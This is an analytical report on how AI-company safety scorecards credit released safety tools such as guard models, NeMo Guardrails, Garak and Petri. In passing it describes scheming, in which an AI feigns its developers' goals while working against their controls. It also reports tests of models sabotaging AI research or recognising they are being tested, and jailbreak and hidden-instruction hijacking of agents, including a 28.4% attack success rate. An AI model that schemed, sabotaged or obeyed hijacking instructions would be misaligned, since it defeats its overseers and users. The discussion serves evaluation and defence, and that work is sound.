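The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a simpler rubric in 2024. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed the rubric without applying it to any company. Because this rubric also grades frameworks, a released tool would matter only as part of the safeguards or tests that a framework describes.

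A grader using this rubric might still rate NVIDIA more favorably. One of its criteria is robustness, which is broad enough that the grader must decide which practices satisfy it. A grader might give credit for several layers of open-source guardrails without requiring a threshold for each one. Stelling and colleagues chose narrower criteria so that companies would know exactly what to improve. They expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on the broader rubrics too, but the reverse may not be true.

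### Reasons for leaving releases out

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including its research, so a paper about a released tool could have counted. SaferAI has since narrowed the ratings to frameworks and gives three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep managing risk, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Companies also publish very different amounts, which could favour the large ones. The third reason, which has little to do with tools, is that the reports accompanying new models vary too much to compare.

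In a 2022 paper, Anthropic described a method of searching for unknown risks. SaferAI points out that if the method is missing from Anthropic's current framework, a rater can't tell whether the company still uses it. The same reasoning applies well to released tools, because a tool can stay online long after its maker has stopped using it.

Putting a tool in its framework also places a company under more of an obligation. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Raters can also compare successive versions of a framework to see what a company has dropped, whereas outsiders would probably never know if it quietly stopped using a released tool that the framework didn't mention. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards, but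 by August it had dropped the commitment, and SaferAI lowered xAI's scores.

### What the ratings miss

The main drawback of this approach is that it ignores benefits to other developers and their users. NVIDIA is an extreme case because it says it isn't currently developing frontier models. If its safety tools reduce the risks from frontier AI, they probably do so mostly through other companies' systems, which SaferAI doesn't consider when scoring NVIDIA.

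That benefit may be smaller than the number of tools suggests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that NVIDIA's framework emphasises risks in particular domains as well as catastrophic ones. NeMo Guardrails includes checks for factual errors and sensitive data, which are useful to a business but have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control. SaferAI's scores also don't measure whether the tools work.

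The ratings can also give more credit for promises than for practice, as SaferAI admits. It notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report despite committing to share its test results. NVIDIA's scores show the same weakness on a smaller scale. SaferAI gave the company 75% for risk culture, largely because NVIDIA wrote about "embedding risk-aware practices" in its employees' daily work. This added about 0.6 points to NVIDIA's total, almost as much as its description of NeMo Guardrails did. Outsiders can download and test the guardrails but can't easily check what NVIDIA's engineers do every day.

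Google DeepMind probably loses the most from the narrow scope of SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI gave it 20% and Meta 21%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI's one-point gap is too small to mean much, but AI Lab Watch's gap is 15 points. Stelling and colleagues explain that other ratings consider research and the reports on new models, while theirs depends on explicit commitments. They add that Google DeepMind often writes "may" where a firmer promise would score higher. SaferAI's ratings are therefore a poor measure of how much a company contributes to safety research.

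SaferAI could reduce the bias towards promises without crediting releases. It says that judging the quality of a company's safeguards would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work. When a company names a public tool in its framework, raters can produce some of that data themselves. They could put NeMo Guardrails around an open model, attack it with Garak, and see how many attacks get through. They still wouldn't know how NVIDIA configures the software for its own products, but they would have better evidence than the company's description.

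## How academic comparisons and research counts treat released tools

In a 2025 academic study of promises that companies made to the White House, a company can get credit for making a safety tool instead of doing research. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI has a rule that credits companies for making safety tools. Other comparisons either measure something else or define safety research in ways that leave it unclear whether most tools count.

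### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and researching risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

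OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13%, and the average was 53%.

One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, a phrase the White House did not define. Wang and colleagues give a company the point if it "produces research or develops research tools to implement safeguards and conduct safety evaluations". Twelve companies received the point for very different kinds of work.

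| Company | Evidence accepted for safety research |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Shared tools for safeguards and safety evaluations |
| Microsoft | Safety tools from its Azure AI business |
| NVIDIA | Open-source toolkit for safer chatbots, almost certainly NeMo Guardrails |
| Scale AI | WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge |
| Meta | Safety tools for developers, and published research |
| Salesforce | Open-source library for auditing AI, and published research |
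| Anthropic | Research on supervising and interpreting models |
| Google | Published and funded research |
| Apple, IBM | Published research |
| Cohere | Research grants, and permission to stress-test its models |
| OpenAI | Its Preparedness Framework |

Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Scale AI got the point for tools alone, if a public test counts as a tool. The scorers needed only enough evidence to justify a yes, so these companies may well have done research too. The point is worth 3.3% of the total. Without it, NVIDIA would fall from 50% to 47%, and Scale AI, which tied with Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI at 37%, would be second from last.

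Yes-or-no scoring gives one toolkit as much credit as Anthropic's whole research programme. Wang and colleagues accept that this loses information, but they wanted narrow questions that left less room for the scorers' opinions. Where the White House's wording was vague, they scored leniently, crediting constructive steps even if the company's other behaviour contradicted them. OpenAI's point is still hard to explain, because the Preparedness Framework is a safety policy, not research or a tool. OpenAI would presumably have earned the point for its published papers anyway.

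The study is stricter when a tool is offered as evidence of how a company runs its own business. It did not count Meta's guard models as evidence that the company gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority. Scale AI earned nothing for WMDP under red teaming, because making a test for other companies' models doesn't show that it tests its own. NVIDIA and IBM provide security services to clients but got no credit for protecting their own model weights, since neither clearly said that it applied the same measures to its own models. This seems right, because a rater can treat a tool as a contribution to other people's safety without assuming that its maker uses it.

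Tools also helped some companies earn the point for privacy. Microsoft got it for privacy tools, and IBM got it for research and an open-source toolkit. Without its two points for safety and privacy tools, Microsoft would have scored 67% rather than 73%.

The child-protection criterion mentions releasing tools that make it harder to use AI for child exploitation, but most companies earned the point through partnerships with child-safety organisations. Adobe earned it partly by using PhotoDNA, software that recognises known abuse images. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, but the study credited it for working with the nonprofit Thorn. Similarly, SaferAI counted Meta's Llama Guard model as evidence for NVIDIA but not for Meta.

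### Credit for detectors, and for not needing one

Four of the 30 indicators concern provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from. A company earns a point on one of the four if it has developed a tool for checking whether its own systems made a given image or recording, even if the public can't use the tool. Google got the point for SynthID, and OpenAI got it for software that estimates how likely an image is to have come from its DALL-E 3 generator. Meta got it after saying it was building tools to identify such content.

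Eight companies, including Anthropic, IBM and NVIDIA, received all four provenance points because their flagship models don't produce images or audio. Apple, whose models do, received none. Releasing a safety toolkit, by comparison, earned one point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many companies met these indicators "vacuously", but the totals still include the points.

Without the four provenance indicators, OpenAI still leads with 81%, and Apple is still last with 15%. Scale AI drops from 37% to 27%, so its lead over Apple shrinks by about half. Removing its point for WMDP would have a much smaller effect.

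### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses, and the index looks at one flagship model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 for Google and o3 for OpenAI. The index does not cover tools like Gemma Scope 2 that are made for a company's smaller open models.

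The indicator most relevant to released tools is whether a company provides "built-in or recommended mitigations against adversarial attacks" for developers who use its model. A guard model would presumably qualify, but so might a filter built into the company's own service or a recommendation to use another company's guard model. A company could therefore get the point without releasing anything.

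Other kinds of tool could help with a few more indicators:

- **Watermark detectors:** The company must disclose how it detects content generated by its model. It doesn't have to give anyone the detector.
- **Evaluation software:** Three indicators ask for the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the company's tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. A general tool such as Petri would satisfy them only if the company also published the prompts it had used.

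A company with excellent tools of every kind might gain about five points out of 100 this way, and could get some of those points without releasing a tool. Disclosing how much water a company used to train its model is worth one point, the same as providing safeguards to developers.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the average was about 41. It scored so high mainly because it disclosed far more than its competitors, including information on six indicators that no other company satisfied. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, publishes its flagship model's weights and wrote its own report for the researchers, all of which are associated with high scores in the index. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into disclosure.

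Released safety tools can't explain IBM's lead. The index has five indicators on safeguards for people who use or build on the model. If IBM had failed all five, it would still have scored 90, ahead of second-place Writer at about 73.

Meta's result also suggests that releasing tools makes little difference to the score. Meta's score fell by 29 points, or about half, between the 2024 and 2025 editions, although it released the guard model Llama Guard 3 in that period. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators, because Wan and colleagues substantially revised the list. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues class as open developers, averaged 30.

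The transparency index and the White House study can rank the same companies very differently. In the study, which scored companies on keeping their promises to the White House, OpenAI came first and IBM got only 53%. On the transparency index, OpenAI was in a middle group that averaged 36.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch scored seven companies on seven categories of action against catastrophic risks. One category, boosting safety research, made up 14% of the overall score. It covered doing research focused on extreme risks and publishing it so that other AI companies could benefit, mentoring outside researchers, and giving them deep access to models.

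The definition doesn't mention tools, but releasing a tool serves a similar purpose to publishing research so that competitors can use it. An interpretability tool would probably have counted if Stein-Perlman thought it useful against extreme risks. Gemma Scope 2 came out about three months after Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the scorecard doesn't cover it.

The table gives the research scores from the site's last version and from July 2025. The two right-hand columns use the July category scores and weights. Meta's research score of 28%, for example, contributed 0.14 × 28 = 3.9 points to its overall score.

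| Company | Research score, last version | Research score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2025 | Points from research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 70% | 68% | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 52% | 56% | 21.0 | 7.8 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 37% | 17.4 | 5.2 |
| Meta | 25% | 28% | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 15% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 8% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 0 |

Research accounted for about 85% of Meta's overall score in July and about a third of Anthropic's. Meta got 1% for assessing the risks of its models and 2% for preparing for scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while working against their controls. It got 0% in the other four categories, so it is the obvious company to examine for signs that research credit inflates scores. In the last version, Meta's risk assessment score rose to 6%, while its research score slipped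 to 25%.

Part of Meta's research score may be credit for publishing its model weights. AI Lab Watch gave DeepSeek a research score of 8%, even though DeepSeek had no entries in the Future of Life Institute's count of safety publications. This is probably because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, which gives outside researchers deep access. The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a grading sheet for an earlier edition of its index, lists both companies' weights under that heading. If Meta received similar credit for its weights, its publications and tools earned it perhaps 17% to 20%.

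Meta's guard models couldn't have helped Meta in AI Lab Watch's category on preventing misuse, because that category covered only models that a company runs on its own servers and offers to customers through an API. Llama Guard is most useful to people who download a model and run it themselves, where Meta can't impose any filter. AI Lab Watch had no category for helping those people directly.

Small differences between these scores probably mean very little. On the site, Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When a reader of his post announcing the rebuilt site, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean, he defended the numbers as much better than nothing. The scores do seem good enough to show that Anthropic did far more of this work than Meta, but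 not that Meta's research got worse between July and September.

### What counts as safety research

The gap between Anthropic and Meta depends heavily on the definition of safety research. In October 2023, the UK government published 42 recommended safety practices, and six companies published their safety policies at its request. In an early comparison, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of 15, scored the policies against the practices, giving each company up to two points per practice. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta came last with 48%.

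All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too broadly. This practice was worth only 2 of the 84 available points, and every company earned both, so a released tool could hardly have affected the result. Meta scored well on research generally but lost most of its points on protecting its weights and preventing misuse, which are difficult for a company that publishes its models.

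Stein-Perlman, one of the reviewers, later used a much narrower definition for AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute starts from AI Lab Watch's list of papers, so its count is narrow too. The table compares the results of applying four definitions to the same two companies.

| Comparison | What counts as safety research | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-led review, 2023 | Any research to advance AI safety | Met | Met |
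| White House study, 2025 | Safety research, or tools for safeguards and evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| AI Lab Watch, last version | Research on extreme risks, plus help for outside researchers | 70% | 25% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm | 46 entries | 9 entries |

Meta does as well as Anthropic under the two broad definitions, but gets between a fifth and just over a third as much credit under the narrow ones.

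This was already disputed when AI Lab Watch launched in 2024. The site's first version had a category for alignment research and said that companies outside the leading group published almost none. A critic objected that Meta had published dozens of papers it called alignment research. The critic argued that some of them were not very different from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers using written principles.

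The critic considered Meta's papers general research on making models more capable, and didn't think they deserved credit as safety work. But he complained of inconsistency, arguing that if Constitutional AI counts, similar work from Meta should too. He said a rater shouldn't decide by whether the authors belong to a particular community or whether "alignment" appears in the title.

Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and said he disagreed with some of the critic's facts, but didn't say which. The rebuilt scorecard is a better answer because its criterion is research focused on extreme risks. That is a reason to leave out a paper about making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, regardless of its author or title.

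Some tools are still hard to classify under the new definition. Constitutional AI makes today's chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, and it might also help people supervise future systems whose work they can't check themselves. A rater will count it only if they care more about the second use than about the product improvement. Guard models are hard to classify for the same reason.

The critic also worried about incentives, because companies can easily present work on building more capable systems as "scalable oversight", the usual name for research on supervising AI that outperforms people. If a rating gives points for that label, companies have a reason to use it more freely. A rater could check a released tool more directly than a label, for instance by measuring how often a guard model blocks requests for dangerous biological information.

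Broad definitions also require judgment. Wang and colleagues did not count Adobe's research on fairness as AI safety research, even though the relevant White House commitment mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". They also gave Stability AI no credit for publishing model weights and documenting its data, though they accepted that this helps others do better safety research. Both decisions are defensible, but another team could easily have decided differently. The study gives a reason for every score, so readers can see these judgments.

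Choices about what to include can change a ranking based on publication counts. If "dozens" means at least 24 papers and none of them is already on the Future of Life Institute's list, adding them would raise Meta from 9 entries to at least 33, more than OpenAI's 28. A looser rule would presumably lengthen OpenAI's list as well, so Meta might not overtake it.

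## Deciding whether a release qualifies for credit

A rater who wants to credit released safety tools still has to decide which releases count. Launch announcements are poor evidence, because a company writes them when a tool is new and chooses which results to show. Licences, repositories and technical reports are better. They let a rater answer six questions, in this order:

1. What exactly did the company release? The download page shows whether outsiders get weights, code or data, or can only send requests to a service that the company runs.
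2. Does the licence allow real use? Its text shows whether a business may put the tool in a paid product, modify it and pass it on.
3. Can outsiders reproduce the stated performance? They need the test data, the settings and any prompts the company used.
4. Does anyone maintain the tool? Version histories and release notes show when someone last fixed a fault.
5. Does the company use the tool, or something stronger, on its own products? Companies sometimes say so in technical reports, safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models.
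6. Has the rating already credited the same work as a paper? The rater can look for the tool in the rating's list of publications.

The rater can deny credit without checking further if the company released only a hosted service or if the licence rules out ordinary use, because outsiders then have no tool they can rely on. If the test data is private or the repository is inactive, the tool may still help people, so the rater can credit the release but not the performance or upkeep that the company hasn't shown.

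The table gives the answers for three guard models (Meta's Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) and two testing tools (Anthropic's Petri and NVIDIA's Garak).

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Petri | Garak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2025 | October 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | Copyright from 2023 |
| Contents | Weights | Weights | Weights, some test data | Code, test scenarios | Code, attack prompts |
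| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 plus usage policy | Apache 2.0 | Open source | Apache 2.0 |
| Can outsiders check performance? | Yes, on public tests | Partly, main test is private | Mostly, one test is private | Yes, by rerunning tests | Yes, by rerunning scans |
| Latest sign of upkeep | Still in Meta's documentation, August 2026 | New policies for teenage users, 2026 | New benchmark, October 2025 | Version 3.0, May 2026 | Version 0.18.0, current in December 2026 |
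| Company's own use | Not stated in Meta's guide | Stronger version in-house | Used to train a small model | Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 | Tests models before release |
| Existing write-up | Original Llama Guard paper | Technical report, 2025 | Technical report, 2025 | Research post, 2025 | Paper, 2024 |

All five qualify, although there is little evidence that Alibaba still maintains Qwen3Guard or that Meta uses Llama Guard 4 on its own products.

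### Contents and licence

Weights and code are worth more to outsiders than access to a service, partly because people can keep using them if the company loses interest. ROOST said that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* notes that OpenAI helped found ROOST, so ROOST isn't neutral, but its statement is basically right about any model that people have downloaded under a permissive licence.

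Apache 2.0 is the easiest licence to judge because it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially. OpenAI releases its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 but adds a separate usage policy, so a rater has to read that too. Meta distributes Llama Guard under its own Llama Community License and requires people to accept the terms before downloading it. A custom licence shouldn't disqualify a tool by itself, but the rater should check whether it restricts use by company size, country or line of business, since such limits could exclude the developers who most need the tool.

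People can also use a guard model's weights for purposes other than guarding. gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, a general-purpose reasoning model, so it can be used as a chatbot, though OpenAI advises against it. OpenAI tested it in that role and reported in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the guard models were generally about as safe as the originals and that their training had added no biological or cybersecurity data. Anyone could already download gpt-oss, so the guard version probably adds very little risk. Releasing a guard model built from a private system could add more risk, because it might give people a capable model they couldn't get before.

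### Reproducing the results

OpenAI's main evidence for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from a private test. The model receives several content policies at once, and its answer on a text counts as correct only if it classifies the text correctly under every policy. OpenAI also tested the model on two public datasets, but used its own internal policies on one and a prompt adapted from them on the other. Outsiders can therefore get the data but can't repeat these tests exactly. A rater who wants an independent result would have to write a policy and run the model with it.

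Qwen3Guard is easier to check, but some of its results depend on choices that a reader could miss. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The reported average uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark.

When the mode can vary by benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on English prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier model, PolyGuard. If the mode stays fixed for all seven benchmarks, Qwen3Guard averages about 86 in either mode and loses its lead. Zhao and colleagues can reasonably defend varying the mode, because the benchmarks follow different policies and a developer would pick the mode that suits their product. Still, a rater shouldn't treat 90.0 as the score for a single configuration.

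The private test makes a bigger difference in Chinese. Alibaba built its own set of politically sensitive prompts and responses, and no competitor does well on it. Without that set, the largest Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts shrinks from about 17 points to 5. The other 12 or so points come from data that competitors could not test on, in a category whose boundaries Alibaba chose.

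Petri and Garak measure other systems, so a rater mainly needs to know whether outsiders can run them and inspect the results. Garak sends each prompt five times by default and logs every attempt. Petri uses a second model to score conversations, so results may differ a little between runs. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, which suggests the tool is useful outside the company that built it.

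### Tools that change hands

Petri has a good maintenance record. Three months after the launch, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 test scenarios and new ways to stop models from recognising a test. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic transferred the tool to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as more neutral.

A transfer like this could be a responsible way to keep a tool independent, or a way to stop supporting it without openly abandoning it. The new owner's record helps a rater judge which is more likely, and it is encouraging that Meridian already maintains other evaluation tools, including Inspect and Scout. A rater should still credit Anthropic for building Petri and maintaining it until the transfer. For later versions, Anthropic should get credit only for staff or money it continues to provide.

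Garak moved in the opposite direction, to NVIDIA's GitHub organisation, according to its installation instructions. The copyright notice in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* names Leon Derczynski and starts in 2023. A rater therefore can't assume that NVIDIA built Garak from scratch. NVIDIA can still earn credit for maintaining it, and that work has been substantial. The tool now has more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to make a model fail, and it can test finished applications as well as bare models.

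### Work that has already earned credit

Four of the five tools have a paper or technical report, though Llama Guard's covers an earlier version. The fifth, Petri, has a research post. A rater who copied the Future of Life Institute's list of research and added an indicator for tools could therefore credit the same work twice. The rater could avoid this by crediting the research under publications and using the tools indicator only for the company's later work, such as fixing faults and supporting new models.

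Anthropic could get even more credit than that for Petri. The tool came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which the Future of Life Institute already counts as support for outside researchers. Using Petri on Claude could also raise Anthropic's score on testing indicators. Some of this is fair, because training researchers and testing Claude are separate achievements from releasing the tool. But a rater should record which achievement each point is for, or one project could raise a company's score in four places.

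### Gaining credit without merit

A rater could also give a company credit for a release that deserves little or none. Several releases have features that could mislead a rater in this way, though none of the examples here shows that a company was trying to improve its rating.

The simplest way to get more credit is to split one tool into several releases. Qwen3Guard comes in two versions, one that judges a whole text and one that checks a response as another model writes it. Each version comes in three sizes, which makes six models, and Qwen offers them on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. A rater who counted models would credit Alibaba with six guard models, and one who counted download links could credit it with twelve.

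Meta's tools overlap too. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small models that detect attempts to hijack or jailbreak another model. *Cybersecurity for Agents* describes LlamaFirewall, a system in which Meta packages Prompt Guard 2 with two other tools. Similarly, NVIDIA offers Garak both on its own and inside a container for its evaluation software.

Separate releases of the same tool can be useful. The smaller Prompt Guard model, for example, helps developers with little computing power, and a container can save developers installation work. To avoid counting a tool twice, the rater can treat releases as one tool if they share a technical report, training data or most of their code.

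New versions need similar care because they aren't always better. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as a replacement for the larger Llama Guard 3 models. But when Zhao and colleagues tested both generations on text, Llama Guard 4 averaged lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on all six groups of tests they reported. The testers work for a competitor, and their tests didn't measure Llama Guard 4's ability to judge text and images together. Meta probably deserves some credit for the image support, but not for an improvement in every respect.

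Relabelling a commercial product is harder to detect. Warning signs include a licence that permits only evaluation, a compulsory account, and free code that does nothing without a paid service. A rater can also search older product pages to see whether the company used to sell the same thing under another name.

NVIDIA offers NeMo Guardrails both as an open-source library and as a packaged microservice that is free for research, development and testing. The library is clearly a released safety tool, while the microservice looks more like a trial version of a product. NVIDIA is open about the difference, so this isn't relabelling, but a careless rater could credit both. The library can connect to filters from other companies, including the security company F5, so the rater should test it with every paid service switched off to see what NVIDIA has given away.

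**Abandoning a tool after launch** leaves more evidence, but that evidence is easy to misread. By June 2026, Meta had archived its original code repositories for Llama 3 and Code Llama but still listed PurpleLlama, the collection that includes Llama Guard, as an ordinary public repository. This shows only that Meta hadn't formally closed PurpleLlama. In August, Meta's documentation still featured Llama Guard 4, 16 months after the release date in NVIDIA's model catalogue (NVIDIA, 2025). By then, Meta's newest models belonged to a different family, Muse.

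Qwen3Guard is a more worrying case. As of March 2026, the latest item in its project news was a benchmark from 16 October 2025. Its streaming version also doesn't run on version 5 of Transformers, a popular library for running AI models, because that version removed functions the guard model needs. Developers can still run it on an older version of Transformers, but this will become more awkward if nobody updates the guard model.

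NeMo Guardrails shows why upkeep matters for safety as well as convenience. NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, which listed version 0.24.1 as current in November 2026, describe two recently fixed faults. The software could treat a check as successful when it couldn't read the safety model's answer, and when it couldn't run the type of check a user had asked for, it could report a pass without warning that the check hadn't run. If a company stopped maintaining its tool, such faults might remain while developers continued to trust the results.

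A guard model's weights need fewer repairs than software that connects to many other systems, so a rater shouldn't expect monthly releases. But attackers develop new methods, and a guard model that nobody retrains will probably miss more attacks over time. It seems fair to credit a release in the year it appears and to require a recent fix, update or test before crediting it again.

**Releasing a weaker tool than the company uses itself** is the only practice here that a company has clearly documented. On OpenAI's private test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the company's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. But on one public dataset the two were statistically indistinguishable, and on the other Safety Reasoner led by only two percentage points.

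OpenAI's internal setup also includes smaller, faster classifiers that select which content Safety Reasoner should examine. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets only part of what OpenAI uses and would have to find or build the rest. The idea isn't secret, since OpenAI recommends this approach to developers.

The released model is still useful, and a company may have good reasons not to publish its exact defences, since attackers could study them. The rater should credit OpenAI for the model it released, not for Safety Reasoner, but should not deduct points for the gap between the two. The rater only knows about the gap because OpenAI published the comparison, and a penalty would discourage other companies from publishing such comparisons.

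### Tools that accompany open-weight models

Guard models are especially hard to credit when a company releases them alongside an open-weight model that has little protection of its own. The company can say it has given developers a free safety tool, but a critic can reply that developers need the tool only because the company released that model.

Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to work with its open Llama 4 models, and its *Llama Protections* recommends that developers filter everything that goes into or comes out of a language model. On 10 August 2026, Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run locally and can carry out tasks as an agent. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), attacks on the model succeeded 28.4% of the time in a version of AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. This rate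 fell between those of two comparable open models from Google and Alibaba. NVIDIA's documentation, *Muse Glimmer*, tells developers to test the model for their own purposes and "add appropriate guardrails".

A guard model can reduce only some of the risk from published weights, because it works only if the person using the weights chooses to run it. A business that builds a customer-service bot has good reason to install one, while someone who downloads a model to write malware will leave it out. A rater can therefore credit a guard model for making honest developers' products safer, but shouldn't count it as protection against deliberate misuse by people who run the weights themselves.

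Even for honest developers, the size of the benefit depends on what the tool is compared with. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, one of Alibaba's small open models, on prompts that included many jailbreaks. They then added Qwen3Guard, which monitored the model's answers and made it go back and try again when it began to write something unsafe. Separately, they used Qwen3Guard's judgments to train a safer version of the model, and released that version too.

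| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe responses, reasoning off | Safe responses, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| Original with Qwen3Guard running | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| Safer version, no guard running | 86.5% | 83.4% |

Another Alibaba model judged these responses. WildGuard, a guard model from outside the company, gave all three versions higher scores but ranked them in the same order.

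With reasoning off, Qwen3Guard raises the share of safe responses by 38 points over the original model, which makes it look like a major contribution. But Alibaba could also make the model about as safe through training, which worked better than the guard with reasoning on. A developer who downloads the trained version doesn't need the guard to reach that level of safety.

If a rater measures a guard model by how much it improves its maker's own model, the company gets more credit for publishing a less safe model. The guard could add 38 points to Qwen3-4B because the original model was so easy to jailbreak. If Alibaba had published only the safer version, even a perfect guard could have added at most 13.5 points.

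The rater can avoid rewarding this by choosing a different baseline. When a guard model protects its maker's own open model, it should earn credit only for safety beyond what similar models already have built in, because anything less only repairs a flaw in the maker's own product. When developers use the guard with another company's system, the whole improvement should earn credit, because the guard's maker didn't create the problem. Llama Guard would earn some credit this way, since developers can also use it through NeMo Guardrails to protect models that Meta didn't make.

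gpt-oss-safeguard is much less of a repair. OpenAI doesn't offer the gpt-oss models through its own API or ChatGPT, so it can't filter what people do with them, and a guard model is a sensible thing to provide. But the larger gpt-oss model already avoided unsafe answers about 98% to 99% of the time in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The guard model's main purpose is to apply a developer's own policy to content from any source, including posts that people write on a forum.

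Raters will often lack the data to separate repairs from contributions precisely, because companies seldom know which models their users are protecting. They can at least check whether the tool works with other companies' models, and whether the company published its own model's results with and without it. They should also check that the rating counts the model's own weakness, as the Future of Life Institute's index does for Mistral, whose flagship model did badly at refusing harmful requests. If raters ignored that result but gave Mistral points for its guard model, Shieldstral, the company would gain points for the repair without losing any for the fault.

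## Estimating how much risk a released tool removes

A release can qualify for credit and still do little to reduce risk. It reduces risk only if someone adopts the tool, the tool catches harm in real use, that harm would have mattered, and the adopter would otherwise have had less protection. A rater can find some evidence on each point, but the easiest numbers to get, such as downloads and benchmark scores, can be very misleading.

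### Who uses the tool

Hugging Face, where companies publish model weights, provides the obvious measure of a guard model's adoption, a download count based on file requests rather than people. *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests only for certain "query files" in each model, so that a model split into many files isn't counted many times. But Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that the figures aren't deduplicated by user. One developer whose automated tests fetch a guard model every hour could add hundreds of downloads a month.

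Download counts can also be too low. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, points out that a large company may download a model once and copy it to its own servers. Other users never download the model at all. For example, Cloudflare sells access to Meta's Llama Guard 3 as a hosted service, *llama-guard-3-8b*, and Hugging Face's figures wouldn't include those customers.

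Some downloads are only trials. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* records that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, installed OpenAI's guard model on a lab machine to see whether something like it could reduce moderators' workload. Wikimedia called this work preliminary, so a rater shouldn't use it to credit OpenAI with protecting Wikipedia.

Download counts are still some evidence of use. *The ATOM Report* found that they correlate strongly with all the other available usage data. Raters can also filter the counts to make them more reliable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts at most one download per user per day and, for its main rankings, ignores downloads of models more than a year old, because automated systems dominate the figures for old models. The age limit would work badly for safety tools, since a guard model that businesses still rely on after two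 years may do more good than a new one.

Likes and stars are weaker evidence, because people can give them without running the tool. On Hugging Face, likes only loosely track downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a correlation of 0.36 between the two, where 1 would mean that they rank models identically.

Companies can get better data than raters can. Publishers on Hugging Face's most expensive plan get a log of individual requests, which they can use to count unique downloaders. A rater could ask the company for that number and for the names of a few large users willing to confirm what they do with the tool.

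A released tool's largest users probably matter most to how much risk it removes. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day internet scan that found 175,108 computers running open models through Ollama. About 13% of the machines accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, while more than a third appeared only once. The scan covered only publicly reachable machines, so it would have missed most businesses that run a guard model properly on a private network. But if those businesses' usage is anywhere near as uneven, a rater would learn more from looking at ten big adopters than from a total count of several thousand.

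### How much harm the tool catches

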